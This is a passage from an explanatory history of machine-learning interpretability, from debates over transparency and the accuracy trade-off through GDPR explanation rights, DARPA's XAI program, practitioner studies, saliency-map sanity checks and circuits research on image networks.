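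Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output afterwards. He divided transparency into three kinds:

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Example that has it | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | the junk filter with three weights | a decision tree with thousands of branches |
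| Decomposability | Each input, weight and step has a meaning | the 56 graphs for pneumonia | a weighted sum of unnamed features |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how training behaves, for example that it reaches a single solution | logistic regression | a deep neural network |

A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. Mathematicians understood how to train the weighted sums in the image-recognition programs that AlexNet beat, but people could not interpret the inputs to those sums. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks.

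Weights with clear labels can mislead too. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without these factors, vaccination may seem to raise the risk, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

Post-hoc explanations let engineers keep an accurate black box. A program can show a doctor similar past cases, generate a sentence, or fit a simple model that imitates the network near one case. It can also draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. Researchers later found that some of these maps fail basic tests. Lipton warned that engineers who adjust explanations until users like them may produce plausible but false ones. His example was university admissions, where officials' explanations that applicants were chosen for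 "leadership" have hidden racial discrimination.

Lipton was equally wary of giving up accuracy to please people. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) begins with a researcher's complaint that doctors refuse a correct diagnosis unless the network can explain it. Using a simpler model to win the doctors over could make care worse if that model makes more mistakes.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked how anyone could tell whether an explanation helps. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they criticized researchers who assumed that a useful system must be interpretable. They also criticized those who declared a type of model, such as a list of rules, interpretable and then measured how well they could build one. Peng's *When do we need interpretability?* (2017) quoted both criticisms.

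Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. At the first and most demanding, experts do their real work with the system. Doctors might triage patients with and without the pneumonia graphs while researchers count the mistakes. At the second, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation. At the third, researchers measure a stand-in, such as the number of rules, without human participants. Each level is cheaper than the one before and gives weaker evidence. A short list of rules may still confuse a doctor, so the third level makes sense mainly for types of model that have already helped people in experiments.

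By this standard, the pneumonia study provides little evidence. The account of doctors making sense of the asthma rule at a project meeting is an anecdote. Caruana and colleagues supported their claim that the newer model was intelligible by explaining its graphs, but they did not test whether doctors who used the graphs caught more faults.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought people need interpretability only when they have not fully specified the problem. The pneumonia team, for example, wanted to know which patients would die without hospital care, but it trained its models to predict which patients died with whatever care they got. Reading the model helped because nobody had noticed this difference beforehand, which would have allowed the team to look for better data.

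### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Much of the argument assumed that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they understand, as in Karpathy's choice between 90% and 99%. Even Caruana accepted this as a general rule. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he wrote that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible. His own results from 2015 gave little sign of it:

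| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison leaves out neural networks, though Caruana said in 2017 that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since only about 470 of the pneumonia patients in the test data died. The second task used data on nearly 300,000 patients, with 3,956 facts about each, and the additive model still matched boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. But the additive model needed more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the few that mattered most for a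 given patient.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She wanted developers to use inherently interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for people to follow directly. What counts as simple depends on the field. In a definition that Grote and Buchholz quote in *Shaking up the dogma*, she wrote that a model's form should make it "useful to someone" or reflect what people know about the subject.

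Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations was partly logical. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be a second model that does the same job, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the black box is wrong in those cases, and users don't know which they are. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes the black box for one defendant or patient in ten.

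Rudin's best-known evidence was a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and colleagues trained a program to find short rules in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules it found predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

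However, both models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that court records don't contain, so a complex model can find little that a simple one misses. A tie on such data is weak evidence that simple models would match complex ones at labeling photographs, where people agree on nearly every label and a better model can improve accuracy much more.

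Rudin also argued that when many models are equally accurate on the same data, at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to read. Breiman had seen the existence of so many equally accurate models as a reason to distrust any one of them. Rudin's conclusion is plausible but not guaranteed, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing and expert work.

The symposium that hosted the 2017 debate also launched an Explainability in Machine Learning Challenge, according to NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The organizers gave entrants credit records from the company FICO and asked them to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team found that it could predict repayment about as well without a black box, and submitted an additive model that people could inspect.

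Medical data gave similar results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin wrote with colleagues, cites a systematic review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, which covered 71 studies and found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in predicting patients' outcomes. Machine learning did better only in the comparisons at high risk of bias.

All these results come from tables in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests, so people have done much of the work of defining features before training starts. In an image, a single pixel means nothing by itself and the model has to build its own features. Neural networks had won by large margins on tasks of this kind. Critics of Rudin's position could therefore accept all her findings on courts and credit and still use a black box for X-rays.

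Rudin's answer for images was a network that she and colleagues described in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and shows which parts it matched. It was nearly as accurate as similar networks without this feature. But an ordinary network still determines which parts match. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues objected in 2021 that its measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Changes that people can barely see, such as those from compressing an image file, could alter which parts it matched.

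The philosophers Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz think the question has no general answer. They call a choice between two qualities a trade-off only if people can't have both and neither option is clearly better. They argue that one of these conditions often fails once people specify where and why they will use a model. A model for the pneumonia records could be both accurate and understandable, and for holiday photographs the more accurate model is clearly better.

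## Who asked for explanations and how practitioners used them, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, European lawmakers and the US military both asked for explanations of learned software, for different reasons. Researchers also began to survey and interview practitioners, who mostly used explanations to check their own models and win over colleagues, and who often misread them.

### The "right to explanation"

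In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies directly in every EU country and covers foreign companies that process the data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to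 an explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble that gives the reasons for the law but is not itself law.

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman concluded that the EU regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out which inputs matter most, or whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They thought neural networks were perhaps the hardest models to explain. They hoped the law would push computer scientists to design methods that people could explain.

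One of their examples shows how little a model's weights may reveal. They simulated a lender with records of 500 borrowers, white and non-white, who all had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender fitted a logistic regression to the records and offered a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. On the scale that logistic regression uses, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the gap between 95% and 90% is 0.75. The margin of error for a group of *n* borrowers is about 1.96/√(0.0475*n*), which is smaller than the gap only if *n* is at least 145. So when non-white borrowers made up less than about 30% of the records, the lender refused all of them, although they were as likely to repay as everyone else. Nobody could have found the cause in the regression's weights, because the cause was the hand-written rule about confidence.

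Legal scholars soon disputed that the right existed. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding articles entitled people only to a general account of how a system works, which a company can give before it decides anything, and not to the reasons for a particular decision. The Parliament had proposed making explanation a binding safeguard, but the final text mentioned it only in the preamble.

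Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, also doubted that the "strange mishmash of texts" created a firm right to an explanation. They read Article 22 mainly as a right to stop an automated decision unless a human reviews it, and warned that countries might interpret the text differently. The confusion continued in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), which quoted the preamble as if it were a right written into the regulation. It also cited France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which gave people a right to an explanation when a public body used an AI system to make a decision about them.

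### What a credit agency has to explain

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took up the question on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

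According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had reached its decision about her. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU.

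Goodman and Flaxman had therefore been largely right about what people could demand, although the Court relied on the phrase "meaningful information" in Article 15 rather than on the preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had also proposed in 2017 that companies tell people what would have changed a decision. The ruling resembles their proposal, but this does not show that the judges took the idea from them.

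Suppose a credit agency gives people one point for every €500 of monthly income and two for every year at their current address, and requires eight points. A customer whose records show an income of €2,000 and one year at her address has six. The agency could explain the refusal by telling her that she would have passed with an income of €3,000, or with two years at the same address. If she has lived there for five years, she can then see that her data is wrong. But the agency might mention only her income, and neither statement explains why moving house should count against her.

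An agency that uses a neural network could produce the same kind of statement by changing one input at a time and rerunning the network. Hinton's objection to demanding explanations matters less here because nobody has to read the network's weights. The ruling gives customers a way to challenge decisions without requiring companies to use models that people can understand. An engineer who wants to know what else the network has learned needs more than such a statement.

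### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA, whose scored contests in the 1980s had helped make accuracy the main standard, now paid researchers to make models understandable. It formulated its Explainable AI program in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). That was before the EU adopted its regulation, and DARPA gave different reasons. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported the views of David Gunning, who managed the program. He thought a black box might be fine for many commercial uses, but some government, military and medical users needed to know exactly how the system reached its answer.

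In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at a briefing for bidders in August 2016, Gunning (2016) divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of effective explanations. Teams would apply their methods to two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a program picks out events of interest in a mix of text, images and other media, and an analyst has to decide whether to believe it. In autonomy, a program controls a vehicle or other system on simulated missions, and its operator wants to know why it acted as it did. DARPA also wanted a software library that military and commercial developers could build on, according to the call for proposals quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*.

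*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update by Gunning (2017), listed questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including why it did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The engineers at Google Search had also wanted to know how to correct errors, while a customer who is refused a phone contract mainly needs to know why.

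In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described the aim as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" affects how to test an explanation. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, an analyst overrules it 20 times, ten times correctly and ten times wrongly, and still gets 80 right answers. A useful explanation might lead her to overrule 15 of its mistakes and only five of its correct answers, and so get 90 right. A merely persuasive explanation might lead her to accept everything, which leaves her with 80. If researchers measured only how much she trusted the system, they would count the persuasive explanation as a success.

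The four-year research program began in 2017. Its teams tested their systems on about 12,700 people, most of them online and unsupervised. In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that different users need different explanations.

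People's preference for explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations work. Most of these studies were also at the middle level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, with ordinary people doing simplified tasks. Such studies can show that an explanation helps in an experiment, but not that intelligence analysts would make better decisions with it at work.

### What practitioners said they wanted

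In 2018 the website KDnuggets asked readers how often it had been important that people could understand the models the readers built that year. Of more than 500 voters, about 37% answered "always" and another 48% "frequently" (*How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?*, KDnuggets, 2018). The new European law does not seem to have been the main reason for these answers, since together they were more common in the United States and Canada (88.5%) than in Europe (81.9%).

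Readers chose whether to vote, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so. The poll also measured only what they said was important, and a data scientist who says that understanding always matters may still spend only an afternoon on it in a six-month project.

Another survey recorded which methods people used. In 2017 Kaggle, a company that runs data-science competitions, asked thousands of people about their work. Nashville Software School's *Kaggle Releases First ‘State Of Data Science & Machine Learning’ Report* (2017) gives some of the results:

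| Method or data | Share of respondents who used it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.5% |
| Decision trees | about 50% |
| Random forests | 46.3% |
| Neural networks | 37.6% |
| Relational data (linked tables) | 65.5% |
| Text | 53% |
| Images | 18% |

The questions about methods had 7,301 respondents and those about data had 8,024, and people could choose more than one answer. Five years after AlexNet, neural networks were at the center of the debate but still less common in everyday work than readable methods. Most respondents worked with tables, the kind of data for which Rudin had her best evidence that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. They may have chosen logistic regression for reasons other than readability, since it is also quick to train, works with little data and comes early in most courses. Of the 7,376 respondents who named the obstacles they faced, 49.4%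 chose dirty data.

In 2018, Kaggle asked its survey respondents whether they considered machine-learning models to be black boxes, which methods they preferred for explaining a model's decisions, and roughly what percentage of their projects involved exploring what a model had learned. The last question is a better measure of practice than a question about importance, though people may remember their own work too favorably. But Kaggle skipped all three questions for anyone who had no opinion on the importance of explaining models, and only about 13,400 of its 23,860 respondents answered the black-box question. The results therefore leave out many of the people least interested in explanation, and treating the results as representative would exaggerate how much respondents as a whole cared about it.

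### What they used explanations for

Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people who worked with models in industry. The interviewees described interpretability as a social process, whereas research papers usually treated it as a relationship between one person and one model. Those who build a model, those who look for its faults and those who use its results compare their ideas of how it works, often to build trust within the organization. For example, a data scientist might show a manager which inputs a sales forecast relies on, because the manager won't approve a forecast that contradicts experience.

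Interviews with so few people are much better for discovering that a practice exists than for measuring how common it is. If one practitioner in ten does something, 22 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one such person about 90% of the time. But if half of the 22 described the practice, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Hong and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, so even that range would be too narrow.

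Bhatt and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that organizations mostly gave explanations of models in use to their own engineers, who used them to find faults. The people affected by the models seldom received any. The start-up Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for explaining models, led about twenty of the study's interviews, with data scientists who did not yet use such tools. The main group of interviewees was roughly thirty people from about twenty organizations, a third of them from non-profit bodies such as universities and think tanks.

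Lawmakers had wanted explanations for people who were refused credit, but a year after the European regulation took effect, companies had found them more useful for the engineers who built the credit models. An engineer can compare explanations for thousands of cases to find a pattern, such as a model that relies too heavily on one input, while a customer sees only one case and wants to know what to challenge.

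Practitioners also differed in what they wanted. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) describes interviews by Andrea Brennen in which people at universities and research laboratories wanted to understand how a model worked, while others wanted help using its outputs more effectively and responsibly. A hospital manager, for instance, may care more about which patients need a second look than about how a network calculates risk.

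### How data scientists misread the tools

If engineers were the main users of explanations, it mattered whether they understood them. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested this in 2020 by watching 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools and surveying another 197. One displayed the graphs of an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The other, SHAP, is a post-hoc method that divides a black box's prediction into the amount each input contributed. The team planted faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with the average age, to see whether participants would find them.

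The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Some noticed an odd pattern and then thought of a plausible reason for it. People misread the additive model's graphs too, which is a problem for Rudin's position as well as for post-hoc explanation. Caruana, the best-known advocate of such models, was on the team.

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* notes that the participants in Kaur's study came from one large technology company. The study therefore can't show how often data scientists elsewhere make these mistakes. But it observed what people did with a tool instead of asking how they felt about it, so it could record misreadings of graphs that participants didn't notice and couldn't have reported in a survey.

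Training may help practitioners use explanation tools. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested a tool based on the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact supports one answer over another. Most of the ten practitioners in the study managed to answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as prior probability (how common each answer is before anyone looks at the case).

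Suppose a junk filter looks for the word "prize", which appears in 40% of junk messages and 5% of wanted ones. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of those two rates, which is eight, and it stays the same whatever share of the mail is junk. If half of all mail is junk, a message with the word has an 89% chance of being junk. If only 2% is junk, the chance is 14%. Someone who looks only at the evidence will badly overestimate the risk in the second case. The study recommended including a tutorial with every such tool, even for experienced practitioners.

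In a larger experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people predict values such as apartment prices with help from a model. Every participant in a given comparison saw the same predictions, but some could also see how the model calculated them. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The result undermines the assumption that anyone shown a model's workings will catch its faults, but it is weak evidence about engineers who know their data well, because the participants were not professional data scientists.

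### Whether users will know a system's true reasons

Few surveys of AI researchers have asked whether explanations will ever be accurate. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 912 of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand.

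Only 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of 10% to 40%. If the 912 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 20% would be less than three percentage points. A bigger concern is that they may differ from the researchers who didn't respond, since only 15% of those invited took part. The organizers tried to limit this bias by paying people to respond and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

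Being an expert on AI also does not make someone good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Half were asked for the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answers put it 17 years away. The others were asked for the probability in particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The researchers' doubts about explanation are better evidence of what they thought of the technology in 2023 than of what it will be able to do in 2028.

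Their standard was also stricter than the one the Court of Justice later set. A credit agency can truthfully tell a customer that a higher income would have changed the result even if it doesn't know how its network combined her data. Respondents were somewhat more hopeful about the longer term, giving a median answer of "even chance" when asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

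## How interpretability research turned from heat maps to reverse engineering, 2013 to 2021

Data scientists who used SHAP could at least read the names of a model's inputs, such as age or income. Pixels have no such names, so researchers usually tried to explain image-recognition networks with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. In 2018 a team based mainly at Google found that some saliency maps looked almost the same after it replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers. That year Chris Olah, who worked at Google and then at OpenAI, began trying to work out what a network computes from its weights. He and his colleagues later compared this to recovering a program's source code from its machine code.

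### Running a network backwards

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied AlexNet partly because they wanted to improve it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they wrote that without knowing how such networks work, people can develop better ones only by "trial-and-error". They found this "deeply unsatisfactory" as science.

Their method traces a neuron's activity back to the pixels. They give the network a photograph, choose one neuron in a middle layer and set the rest of that layer to zero. Then they undo the network's steps one layer at a time. Between some layers, for example, the network shrinks its data by keeping only the largest value in each small area. The method records where each value came from and puts it back there. The result is a rough image of whatever in the photograph made the neuron respond.

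For each neuron, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine photographs that activated it most and reconstructed what it was responding to in each. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some responded to whole keyboards or dogs. One neuron's nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background.

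The images also revealed faults in AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus then repaired. AlexNet's first layer compares each part of a photograph with a set of small learned patterns, most of which were either very fine or very coarse. They made the patterns 7 pixels wide instead of 11 and moved them across the photograph two pixels at a time instead of four. This cut the error rate of a single network from 18.2% to 16.5%. The images gave them a reason to try these changes, though they might have found the same ones by trial and error.

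They also slid a gray square over photographs and recorded how the network's answer changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active neurons in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the answer depended most on a wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore does not always determine its answer.

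### The gradient as an explanation

Covering every part of a photograph takes many runs of the network. Three researchers at the University of Oxford found a way to rank all the pixels at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* with a model that is just a weighted sum of pixels, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A neural network is more complicated, but close to a particular photograph *I*₀ it behaves almost like a weighted sum:

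*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

Here *S* is the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and *w* contains the rate at which the score changes as each number in the image increases. A color photograph has three numbers per pixel, and the saliency map uses the largest of the three rates, ignoring signs. If a pixel's rates are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, its brightness on the map is 0.05.

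A saliency map of this kind marks the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the network's score for a class. The attack that made a network misclassify a panda as a gibbon uses nearly the same calculation, but with the gradient of the loss instead of the score. The marked pixels often lie on the object, so Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. They got 46.4% wrong, although they had never trained the network to locate anything. The winner, which had been trained to locate objects, got 29.9% wrong.

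A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, which can differ from the effect of a large one. The small network used earlier to illustrate proofs computes *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). At *x* = 2, *y* is 1 and the gradient is zero, so a map based on the gradient would mark *x* as irrelevant, even though reducing *x* to 0 would also reduce *y* to 0. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a blank input to the real one. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, attributes the whole output of 1 to *x*.

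Researchers invented many such variations, often to remove the speckling in the original maps, but they had no agreed way to tell whether a clearer map was also more accurate.

### Maps that survived the loss of the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their team included Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples, and Been Kim, who had called for more rigorous evaluation of explanations.

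The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers to see how much its saliency maps change. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet and drew maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They then randomized the last layer and redrew the maps, continuing layer by layer towards the first until no trained weights were left. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal when the weights are randomized.

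| Method | How it makes a map | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | takes the rate of change for each pixel | changed: passed |
| GradCAM | uses gradients at the last layer that still has a spatial layout | changed: passed |
| Gradient × input | multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | signs changed, outline remained |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients from a blank image to the real one | signs changed, outline remained |
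| Guided backpropagation | discards negative values while working back to the pixels | almost no change: failed |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | almost no change: failed |

They also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. Its maps changed, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they came to resemble a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as having fully passed.

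Methods that multiply gradients by the input produce these outlines because background pixels have a value of 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the gradient is. Suppose three pixels in an image of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is background. With gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8, the map's values are 0, 0.3 and −0.8. With random gradients of −0.9, −0.4 and 0.6, they are 0, −0.4 and 0.6. The signs have flipped, but both maps leave the background blank and mark the digit, so anyone who ignores the signs will see the same shape in both.

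In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images by memorizing them, but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compared the test to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

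Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an old kind of program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. A map that traces edges is worse than no map for finding this fault, because it will outline the boat anyway and reassure an engineer who expects the network to use the boat.

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of colored dots would pass the weight test, because the dots would change with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues presented their results as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

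### Drawing what a neuron responds to

A saliency map concerns one photograph. Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to make an image of what a network had learned about a whole class. They kept the weights fixed, started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score for, say, "goose", with a penalty for extreme pixel values:

maximize *S*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same procedure works for any neuron inside the network. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2009, and Google made it famous in 2015 with the dreamlike images in *Inceptionism*, a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah (then an intern) and Tyka. The post's stated reason for the work was that "we actually understand surprisingly little of why certain models work".

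Without further limits, optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces noise that doesn't look like anything recognizable but activates the neuron strongly, much as an adversarial example does. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reviewed the remedies, such as blurring the image or shifting it slightly at every step. Using a second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the network under study.

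Everything in these artificial images is there because it helped to activate the neuron, whereas real photographs contain many things that merely happen to occur together. A single artificial image can still mislead. One neuron's image had eyes and a curved outline like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, which showed that the neuron mostly responded to fur. It also responded to a spoon of similar color and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

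*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped found. In 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan announced another Distill article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, together with Lucid, a free software library for making the images. People could reproduce the article's pictures in a web browser without installing anything.

### Three claims about what is inside

The images suggested what a neuron responds to but did not explain how the network computed that response. In 2018 Olah began looking for the explanation in the network's weights. He had compared neural networks with programs since at least 2015, when he wrote a blog post likening them to functional programming, a style in which people build programs by combining functions. He can't have taken the comparison from Karpathy's *Software 2.0*, which came out two years later.

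By March 2020 he was leading a team at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out its approach in *Zoom In*, based mostly on InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network. They proposed three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, that the network represents by one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons.
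- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They modeled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survived, and the third was badly wrong.

The researchers' most detailed example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. They generated images that activated these neurons, studied photographs that also activated them, drew artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the next one started. They also examined the weights. A curve neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve neurons in an earlier layer, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects it to each of them. When the two connected neurons respond to similar orientations, the positive weights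 in the grid form a curve.

Suppose five positions along an arc have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have −0.2, and the neuron responds only to totals above 3. An arc that activates the earlier neuron at all five positions scores 5. A straight line that activates it at two of those positions and three others scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the curve neuron does not respond. In the real network, curves in the opposite orientation also lower the total. Olah and colleagues then set the weights by hand to match this account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) followed up with a full article on the subject, *Curve Circuits*.

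The car circuit combines more complicated features. One neuron responds to windows in the upper half of its field of view and wheels in the lower half. Suppose windows add 1 in the upper half and subtract 1 in the lower half, and wheels do the reverse. An upright car would score 2, an upside-down car −2, and a row of windows without wheels at most 1. A threshold of 1.5 would then pick out upright cars.

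In the next layer, however, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes a network harder to edit, since an engineer who changes a weight to correct a mistake about dogs may also change how the network handles cars. It also makes the weights harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them may stand for 25 connections.

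Olah and colleagues thought circuits met a standard that most explanations of whole networks did not. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a particular weight, and anyone can check the prediction. In the first message filter, the programmer could predict the effect of changing the line about prizes, and a few neurons in InceptionV1 had now become almost as predictable.

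There was much less evidence for the network as a whole. The team had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and said it had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model. Even the curve neurons had many small weights whose purpose nobody knew, and such weights can matter together, as tiny changes to pixels do in adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. They had seen curve neurons in several networks, including AlexNet, but had not compared whole circuits systematically.

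### A binary without a source

In 2021 several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and turned to language models. Nelson Elhage and colleagues there described their aim as reverse engineering a network's computations, as a programmer might turn a binary back into readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note from June 2022, Olah worked out the comparison:

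| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activity of the neurons |
| Variable | Neuron or combination of neurons that represents a feature |
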